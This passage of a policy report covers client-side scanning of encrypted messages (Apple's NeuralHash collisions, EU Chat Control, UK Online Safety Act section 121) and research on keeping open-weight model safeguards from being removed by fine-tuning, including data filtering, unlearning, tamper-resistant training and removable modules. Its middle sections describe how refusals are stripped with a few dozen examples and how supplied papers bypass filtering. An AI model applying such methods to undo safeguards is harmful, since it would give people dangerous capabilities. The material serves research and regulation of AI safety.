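e⁻¹ / 30! ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³³

Apple promised something more modest, a chance of less than one in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging an account.

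The calculation covers accidental matches but not deliberate attacks. Apple had already shipped a version of NeuralHash in its phone software, and on 18 August a developer published a working copy. Within hours a researcher made an image of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog. Others soon found ordinary photographs whose fingerprints matched by chance, including one of a nail and one of a pair of skis.

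Apple replied that the final version would be different and that its servers would check every match with a second, secret fingerprint before an employee saw anything. This reasonably answered the fear that someone might frame an innocent person, since the attacker would have to fool both programs and get 30 forged pictures into the victim's account. It did less to prevent evasion, because a collector of abuse images who had a copy of the program could alter each picture until its fingerprint changed. He could also avoid the scanning by turning off iCloud uploads.

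More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and in 2022 "quietly shelved" the plan, in the words of *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). Apple explained the decision in a 2023 letter to a child-protection group, saying that scanning for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible and create new ways for thieves to steal data, much the same warning it had rejected when it announced the plan.

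### The dispute over the list

In October 2021 fourteen computer scientists, most of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, made a general case against the method in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), arguing that scanners can fail, that criminals can evade them and that governments can abuse them. Supporters say scanning on the phone is more private than scanning on a server, because little or nothing leaves the phone unless there is a match. Abelson and colleagues replied that it makes security worse, because anyone can study a scanner installed on a billion phones, whereas a company can keep one on its own servers away from attackers.

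They also objected to searching everybody, which they compared to bulk interception by people's own devices. If a government added a protest leaflet to the list, the phone would search for that too. Outsiders could not easily detect the addition, because they cannot read the fingerprints and the law forbids them to possess most of the pictures.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ officials who had proposed the "ghost" participant, replied in July 2022 with *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022). They argued that online child abuse takes several forms, such as adults trading old images, adults grooming children, and teenagers sharing pictures of each other, and that each calls for different technology. They saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations. Child-protection groups in several countries could vouch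 for every entry on the list of images to scan for, so that no single government could slip in a picture of its own.

That would help against secret tampering, but not if a parliament passed a law requiring a second list, the possibility that worried Apple's critics most.

Levy and Robinson stressed that "details matter", but said their paper was neither a high-level design nor a full security analysis of any particular solution. Researchers therefore again had no specific design to attack. Apple had published one, and researchers found the first collision 13 days later.

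### Ten million false reports a day

Even if a scanner and its list target only illegal material, most of the messages it flags can be innocent. In a hypothetical example, a scanner checks 10 billion messages a day, a tenth of what WhatsApp said it carried in 2020. One message in a million is illegal. The scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages.

illegal messages: 10,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

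correct reports: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

false reports: 9,999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000,000

share of reports that are correct: 9,000 / 10,009,000 ≈ 0.09%

Only about one report in 1,100 is correct, even with an error rate of 0.1%, because there are a million innocent messages for every illegal one. If each report took ten seconds to review, the company would need about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and most of the private messages they looked at would be innocent.

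The result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. For at least half the reports to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1.1 million innocent messages. At the rate Apple found in its test, three in 100 million, the scanner would make 300 false reports a day, and 97% of all reports would be correct.

Matching known images can come close to such rates, because the program only has to recognise a picture that someone has already examined. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, calls the technology effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026). But matching cannot find uncatalogued pictures, which may show a child whose abuse is still going on.

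A company uses a classifier, a program trained on examples, to find new pictures, and it has to analyse conversations to find grooming. The software must judge age, context and intent, and it makes many more mistakes. In 2021 Google's software flagged a San Francisco father's photographs of his toddler's infected groin, which he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore his account.

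A threshold like Apple's would reduce these errors less than Apple's calculation would imply, because that calculation treats false matches as independent. A parent who photographs a child in the bath will probably do it again, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake again.

Real reports are much better than those in the example, partly because many come from matching known images, but they are still not good. According to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received roughly 4,200 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in about a fifth of these and found about a ninth to be plainly innocent.

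### The European Union's retreat from compulsory scanning

On 11 May 2022 the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse regulation that opponents call Chat Control. It would have let a court or an independent authority issue a "detection order" requiring a service, even an encrypted one, to search its users' messages for known and new abuse images and for grooming. The Commission left the choice of technology to the companies, so a service that could not read its users' messages would have had to find a way to search them.

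The European Parliament rejected much of this in November 2023. It wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and to allow detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, needed two more years to agree among themselves. Several governments objected to compulsory scanning, and in October 2025 Germany publicly opposed scanning people who were not under suspicion.

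The Council finally adopted a position on 26 November 2025 that dropped the obligation to scan, but opponents were not satisfied. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the writer Ken Macon, who thought the text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily".

Voluntary scanning needs a law too, because European privacy rules would otherwise restrict companies' searches of private messages. A temporary exception had allowed it since 2021. That exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Parliament voted on its renewal in March. Tsai quotes the campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer, who reported that the Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by one vote. Lawmakers did not adopt a new exception until July. It lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

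*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the dispute by then between the Council, which wanted to let services choose to scan all their users, and the Parliament, which wanted to require them to scan suspects. The Parliament was more worried about privacy, yet it was the one asking for compulsory scanning. Its position has some logic, because a judge's order against named suspects is close to a traditional wiretap, while five companies (Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo) already scan without such an order.

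The sixth round of political talks, on 29 September 2026, ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, described by the anoni.net community, at least nine governments favoured letting companies look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would accept only searches for known images. France presented giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that officials were apparently discussing how to bypass the Parliament's negotiating team.

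On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal by Ireland, which was chairing the Council, that made the concession look less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the German bar association warned the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and that companies might then scan messages on users' devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

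National ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought success was far from certain. If the negotiators fail, the temporary exception continues until 2028. Four and a half years after the Commission's proposal, no company in the EU is under an order to scan encrypted messages. Objections from a few governments and the Parliament did more to prevent such orders than any technical test, because the Commission never chose a technology that anyone could test.

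### Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act

Section 121 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to send a company a "technology notice" about child abuse content, including content in private messages. A notice about terrorism can cover only public content.

A notice can order the company to use "accredited technology", meaning a tool that Ofcom or its appointee has certified as meeting minimum standards of accuracy approved by a minister. The company must then make any changes to the design of its service that the tool needs to work effectively. Alternatively, a notice can order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool that meets the standards. Ofcom must consider how far the technology has developed when it sets deadlines for that work. Parliament therefore expected that Ofcom might demand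 tools that did not exist yet.

Signal said in 2023 that it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp also refused to weaken its own. On 6 September, near the end of the bill's passage, Lord Parkinson, the minister handling it in the Lords, said that Ofcom could issue a notice only where scanning was "technically feasible". Context's *UK's Online Safety Bill is nearly ready and not everyone is happy* reported this as an apparent climbdown. According to ScheerPost's *The UK Government Knows How Extreme the Online Safety Bill Is* (2023), Parkinson had earlier written to the Lords that companies had already developed solutions for encrypted services.

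Lord Moylan, a Conservative like Parkinson, objected at once. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), he pointed out that the clause did not contain the condition. If a company claimed that a requirement was not feasible, Ofcom could still impose it. The government did not add the condition, and Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told reporters that the bill had not changed.

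Moylan was right that the text contains no feasibility test. The accreditation rule partly serves as one, because Ofcom cannot order a company to use a tool until one has been accredited. But Ofcom can order a company to develop a tool before any has been accredited. For that, it needs only the published standards, a report from an independent expert, a warning to the company with time to reply, and a finding that the order is necessary and proportionate.

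The Act also makes that finding easier to reach when Ofcom orders a company to develop a tool. Before ordering a company to use a particular tool, Ofcom must specifically consider the effect on free expression, the risk of breaking privacy law, the harm to journalists' sources and whether something less intrusive would work. It does not have to specifically consider any of these before ordering a company to develop one, which is understandable because the side effects of a tool that nobody has designed are hard to assess. Ofcom must still obey human rights law, but a company could spend years building a scanner before Ofcom had to consider those four questions.

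### How to accredit a scanner

Ofcom needed more than two years to work out what "accurate" should mean. In Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026), the draft standards it sent to the government in May, developers answer questions about their tool and Ofcom grades the evidence. A robust and comprehensive answer earns 5 points, an answer with notable limitations 1, and an inadequate one 0. Ofcom converts the points to scores out of 100 for technical performance (T), fairness (F), robustness (R) and maintainability (M), then combines them:

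overall score = 0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M

A tool must score at least 60 overall and in each category, and 80 for the evidence on its measured performance. If Ofcom asked five questions about that evidence, four perfect answers would be enough to reach 80.

The draft sets no maximum false-positive rate. Developers must measure and report the rate and show that they used the results to judge the tool suitable, but a well-documented tool that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand could in principle pass. Ofcom would consider the actual rate later, before sending a notice. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom also rejected compulsory independent testing. That decision is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's statement in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026) that it would have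 no straightforward way to know whether developers had run prescribed tests honestly.

Ofcom judges a tool's accuracy without asking whether it would work on an encrypted service, because Ofcom does not yet know which service would have to use the tool. A tool could therefore be accredited without anyone having tested it on a phone that the suspect controls, which is the hard part of scanning encrypted messages. The draft asks for evidence that a tool can withstand "a wide range of adversarial attacks", but it does not specify how skilled the attacker is or what the attacker knows about the scanner. Tests of safeguards in open-weight AI models depend on the same kind of detail.

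Ofcom noted in the same document that "suitable technology may not currently exist" and added that it did not have to decide the question yet. *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025), by Index on Censorship, an opponent, makes the stronger claim that the government itself has admitted that the technology does not exist.

The government published the final standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom could not use section 121 until then, and its annual report had described this part of the law as "not active" (Ofcom, 2026). By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool.

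On 16 November Ofcom finished a separate set of rules, which would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They would require large platforms to look for abuse images, including new ones, but only in content that users share publicly. Campaigners had also asked for scanning on phones. Ofcom answered that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", but Martin notes that it left client-side scanning to section 121 instead of ruling it out. A scanner inside a messaging app runs on a device but is also part of the company's service, so Ofcom could probably argue that a notice covers it.

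### What an unusable power can do

Supporters of section 121 could say that the power is useful even before Ofcom uses it. The IWF urged Ofcom not to describe its powers in a way that "diminishes the threat" of a notice, because companies might then see less reason to comply. It also wanted Ofcom to encourage client-side scanning and to interpret "technically feasible" broadly, to cover new methods as well as those already in wide use. If a regulator accepts only what the industry already does, companies have little reason to develop new methods.

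This argument has some merit, since car makers and power companies have met standards that they first called impossible. But regulators could measure the emissions from an exhaust pipe or chimney, and they did not need the driver's cooperation. A scanner has to find abuse images on the phone of someone trying to hide them, without exposing everyone else's messages. The British standards do not measure whether a scanner can do either.

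The threat does not seem to have led to a scanner for encrypted messages so far. Meta began turning on end-to-end encryption by default in Messenger in December 2023, less than two months after the Act became law. Signal and WhatsApp stayed in Britain and did not add scanning. A better test would come if Ofcom ordered one of them to develop a tool. The company would have to show what it had tried, Ofcom would have to decide when best endeavours had failed, and a tribunal could hear an appeal. A government that requires AI developers to build safeguards nobody has yet built would also have to decide when a developer has tried hard enough, and whether it may publish its model in the meantime.

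## Experiments in making safeguards survive modification

By the end of 2026, a government could reasonably require the developer of an open-weight model to keep specified dangerous material out of the training data, and to test how the finished model behaves after someone tries to undo its safeguards. It could not require a safeguard that nobody can undo, because no researcher has built one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them laborious.

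Many people already remove safeguards from open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain how a virus spreads may still contain the explanation in its weights. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a question but leaves intact most of what it learned from its training text. Someone who undoes the refusals with a few dozen examples can then get that knowledge without having to teach it to the model.

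If the developer kept the relevant text out of the training data, training on the same few dozen examples produces a model that complies with requests but can give little useful information. The attacker then has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes far more text and computing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that removing a capability is extremely hard once a model has acquired it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view in 2025. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they identified control of the training data and audits by people with full access to the weights as the two most important measures.

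### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of data filtering. Researchers from the institute, the research group EleutherAI and Oxford University trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so any difference between them should come from the filter.

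The filter first searched each training document for terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could check the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used the classifier for the last stage of training, which nearly halved the number of documents discarded from that stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

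The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about virology and laboratory methods that stands in for dangerous knowledge, rather than on real instructions for making weapons. A well-known flaw of the test is that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of questions right, when guessing among the four answers should get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which a model has to rate each answer separately and cannot compare them.

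On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but slightly higher than models protected by circuit breaking, one of the strongest defences developers can add after training. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal signals. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that discarding so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

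Next they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a round of small corrections to the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, more than ten times as long as models whose defences had been added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, so a customer could have removed that defence by accident.

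O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. If such chips rent for $3 an hour, that is

17 hours × 2 chips × $3 ≈ $100

An attacker who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands. The researchers think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good text to train on, and note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and much of the training text came from scientific papers that anyone with library access could collect. The researchers' argument is stronger for unpublished knowledge. Even then, only one group has to assemble the text, because it can post the retrained model for everyone else.

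Putting the information in the prompt is an easier way round the filter. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. When given the abstract, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied abstract.

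O'Brien and colleagues defend filtering on the grounds that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. That is true when one abstract answers the question, but less convincing when the model can search for dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain what went wrong in an experiment. A model without background knowledge might do this badly, as a layman would, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that nobody had directly tested this in large models.

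Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Other researchers had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with virology, which it learns from a small share of documents, but can be abusive or comply with a bad request without any specific knowledge. If they are right, a legislature could require models to lack certain biological knowledge, but filtering would be the wrong requirement for a law against harassment or fraud.

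Computer security is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. But Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of a leading open-weight model in 2026.

### Finer filters

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents may discard a useful textbook because of one chapter, or keep an otherwise harmless article that contains three dangerous sentences. Those sentences can matter because a model can learn from small amounts of scattered text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages, although its developers had selected only English documents.

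Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. The model either read the unwanted words without learning to predict them or saw a blank marker in their place. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small can't do anything truly dangerous, so medicine served as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove, and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

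The researchers measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered whole documents and over 7,000 when they filtered tokens. The token-filtered model scored at about chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a leading model.

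When Rathi and Radford attacked the models with fine-tuning, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method of removing knowledge after training, which is close to the advantage *Deep Ignorance* reported. The figure of 7,000 does not mean that an attacker would have to work 7,000 times as hard.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model actively worse at the unwanted subject during its original training. They filtered the training text, but every so often they showed the model some medical text and reversed the usual correction:

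w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

The plus sign moves each weight in the direction that increases the error L, so the model gets worse at medicine. Between these steps, ordinary training on the filtered text maintains its other abilities. To bring a model with a billion weights to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models had taken 20 times as long, the computing would still have cost only about $2,000. The extra text might be a bigger obstacle in fields where little has been published.

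Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we can't tell how much protection the filter gave.

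### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer who finds a problem afterwards would rather remove the unwanted knowledge from the finished model than train a new one. Methods for removing it are called unlearning. The developer adjusts the weights until the model does badly on a sample of the unwanted text and normally on a sample of text to preserve.

These safeguards usually seem to work until someone trains the model again. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that the best methods last several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Unlearning seems to mostly suppress knowledge rather than erase it.

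*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a compromise called REX for models built from partly separate blocks called experts. The developer adds new experts to a trained model and continues training, with rules that concentrate hazardous knowledge in the new experts while it fades from the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts before publishing the model. This would avoid training a new model from scratch, but some of the hazardous knowledge remains, so the last step is a round of ordinary unlearning to remove it. If an attacker can reverse that step as easily as other unlearning, the method's strength depends on how much of the knowledge had faded beforehand.

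### Training against simulated tampering

Another approach tries to prepare the model for attack. The best-known early example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), published in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model with harmful fine-tuning, checks how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that its attacked copies will behave better. The finished model looks ordinary, but its weights are supposed to be set so that harmful training makes little progress.

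Later the same year, Qi and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. They found that small changes in the attack, such as a different random starting point, training program or dataset, overturned the original conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it required a lot of computing power and careful setup, and earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent.

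Work on the idea continues. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER, which simulates longer attacks. Simulating a long attack at every step of training would cost too much, so the developer runs one, records the total change δ that it made to the weights θ, and reuses that change for a while. The model then trains to reduce

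α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

Here L is the error on safe answers, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the attacked and intact models.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on a collection of harmful examples, then asked it harmful questions from a standard list. After PATCHER, the model complied with 18% of them, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training and 91% after TAR. TAR's poor result comes from a rival group, which may not have tuned it as carefully as its own method. PATCHER's advantage depended heavily on the harmful examples used in the attack. With a different collection, the model complied with 71% of the same questions, only slightly fewer than the 76% after ordinary safety training.

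Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if the attacker keeps training the model. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for instance one who takes only a few training steps or changes the weights only slightly. Some defences are meant to keep the model harmless. Others are meant to make it self-destruct, so that harmful training also ruins its general ability.

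They applied six defences to four published models with seven or eight billion weights each, and ran the same attack at three speeds:

6 defences × 4 models × 3 speeds = 72 runs

In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.37 on a common 0-to-1 measure of how harmful a model's answers are. For one of the four models at the fastest speed, every defended version ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one. One defence did hold on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. But the attack was unsophisticated and did not target the weak points of any particular defence.

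Zloczower and colleagues did not test models trained from scratch on filtered data, so their findings don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But the findings do make it hard to recommend that a law rely on defences added after training.

### Removable modules

Filtering training data removes the same knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need the virology that was filtered out. A company that wanted one version for the public and another for trusted laboratories would have to train two models. It would also have to label its training text accurately, because a model learns from whatever the filter misses.

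*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way around both problems. The developer reserves some of the model's weights for a dangerous subject and arranges training so that text on that subject mainly changes those weights. Deleting them afterwards removes the knowledge. Unlabelled text on the subject also affected mostly the reserved weights, apparently because they were already the part of the model best suited to it.

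In July 2026 the research company AE Studio and Anthropic published a larger version of the idea, called GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The output of a layer is

h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m₅E₅(x)

where x is the input to the layer, E₁ is the general part, which is always on, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, general text updates the general part. Text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the general part. With four modules, one training run produces a model that its owner can set up in 2⁴ = 16 ways.

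Their realistic test used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module worked about as well as never having trained the model on that subject, and barely reduced its general performance. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computation.

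The modules did best when labels were missing. The researchers hid half of the labels, then compared a model trained on filtered data and a model with its modules switched off against an ordinary model at different points in its training. The filtered model predicted the sensitive text as well as the ordinary model did 85% of the way through training, because so much unlabelled text had slipped through the filter. The model with its modules switched off matched the ordinary model at 60%. That figure overstates how much sensitive knowledge remained, because in small models much of the ability to predict a virology paper is just the ability to predict English.

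GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, up to 5 billion weights. The gap between having a subject and lacking it widened as the models grew. That gap is a relative measure, however, and Anthropic notes in its technical account that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms.

Roland and colleagues also tested only mild tampering. Their simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of text for each subject, around a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They did not examine how well the separation holds up after a developer turns the model into a chatbot.

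The method appeals to publishers of open weights mainly for commercial reasons. A company could train one model, sell access to the full version through its own servers, and publish the weights with the sensitive modules deleted. That would make a safeguard requirement cheaper to comply with. But the method is not ready for a law to require. Anthropic calls the results preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, and says it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude products and is not sure it ever will.

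### Leading models

The models in these experiments are small. Those in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues say their models could not compete even with others of the same size. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model, with versions that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Such an experiment would require paying for the most expensive part of development twice.

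The benefit of filtering grew with model size in the experiments of Rathi and Radford and of Roland and colleagues. But a more capable model might learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from general science. According to *Open Technical Problems*, OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, a publicly released model, and found it ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers seldom disclose what they filtered or how much.

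The survey also covers what developers reported about ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned some selection of training data for safety, three of them in a paragraph and one in a dedicated section. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against deliberate tampering before release. The others may have done more than they reported, but a regulator would have had to ask them to find out.

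In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers assumed that gpt-oss's safeguards would fail and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they also let it browse the web, which tested for the weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found when a model was supplied with information. The trained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of biological risk.

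Before publishing its Inkling models in 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines similarly trained versions that complied with harmful requests. It found that these versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available, and released the originals. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that refusals are not a lasting safeguard once the weights are public, and describes filtering as promising but unproven.

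These tests are more useful than checking whether a safeguard survives, because if a model is harmless at its worst, it doesn't matter that users can remove its refusals. But they only work for models that aren't yet very capable. A developer whose model failed would have to retrain it on filtered data or keep the weights private. Thinking Machines says its own approach will have to change as its models improve.

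### What a regulator could measure

Any law that requires safeguards to be "robust" leaves someone to decide how hard testers should try to defeat them. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in steps, tokens, computing or working time, and a safeguard can look strong on one measure and weak on another. Money would be a more natural unit for a regulator, with separate limits for computing and for collecting text, since computing is cheap and collecting text may not be. The regulator would need to revise the limits regularly as computing gets cheaper.

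A single limit also gives developers a reason to build a defence that holds only up to that limit. Zloczower and colleagues cite older advice from computer security that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can make 100 attempts but not 1,000. A regulator could instead ask for a curve showing how much ability an attacker recovers after spending $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and whether recovery is still rising at $10,000. The regulator should count the cost of the attack only once, however many people later use the altered model.

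The regulator would also need questions to test the altered model. Public tests are convenient, but a developer can fit the filter to them. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from the same collection of documents that they later used for the attack, and their test questions belonged to the same benchmark. That was sensible in an experiment, but it makes their result weaker evidence about dangerous biology outside the collection. A secret test would be harder to game and would measure real danger better, but its questions and answers would themselves be hazardous. A government laboratory or a few cleared contractors would probably have to keep and run it, as they do with other dangerous material.

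Setting a pass mark at the level of guessing would be clear, at least for multiple-choice tests. On 868 questions with four answers each, a model that knows nothing should score

25% ± 2 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) ≈ 25% ± 3%

so a score of 35% would show that it knew something or had found a trick. Whether 35% is dangerous is another matter, because the test measures facts and not the ability to carry out an attack. Thinking Machines used a different mark, whether the model adds to the risk from models already available. That is fair to each developer, but it permits more with every release, including releases from countries that have no such rule. A fixed level of danger, like the one OpenAI used, avoids this drift. Someone would have to set the level, and a developer that sets its own has an obvious interest in the result.

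Checking that a developer filtered its data is also difficult, because the finished weights contain no list of the training data. In theory, a developer could prove cryptographically that it had left out certain material, without revealing the rest of its data, but for a large model the proof would require a prohibitive amount of computing. For now, an inspector would have to see the data and the filter, or trust the developer's account.

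It is hardest to judge whether a safeguard that passes today's tests will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Defences added after training have a poor record. TAR passed its inventors' tests but failed when others changed a few details, and the defences in *A Few Steps Further* failed against more of the same attack. Most tests have also used only fine-tuning, although people alter models in other ways, such as merging two of them. When Denning estimated how long Skipjack would last, she could at least calculate how much work it would take to try every key. No similar calculation exists for a model, so testers can only report that the attacks they tried did not work.

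Filtering training data gives somewhat better grounds for confidence than unlearning, because an attacker with a new method would still need to get the missing facts elsewhere. A regulator could give more credit to a model that never saw the material than to one that passed the same test after unlearning. It could also require a new test whenever researchers publish a stronger attack. If a published model failed the new test, the regulator could only warn people and stop the next release.

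## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over open weights, 2026

On 16 July 2026, fifteen days after Anthropic's customers got Claude Fable back, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It was the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's service, but the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It then put them on Hugging Face, along with some of its software for running the model at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

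K3 did nearly as well as the best American models in general rankings. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that it placed third in one ranking, second in another and first in one for web programming. It was also cheaper to use. American companies had just learned that their government could switch off a closed model overnight, and K3 was an open-weight model that they could keep.

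### Accusations of copying

Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking about sanctions against foreign companies that steal from American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Bessent then said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips but would not stop Americans from downloading K3. Some officials were reportedly also considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

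Distillation probably does not explain K3. The first claims were that Moonshot had copied Fable, but customers had had access to Fable for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a critical article on the news site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) reports that several people he spoke to didn't see how Moonshot could have copied Fable that quickly. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had little reason to defend a Chinese competitor, also thought that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

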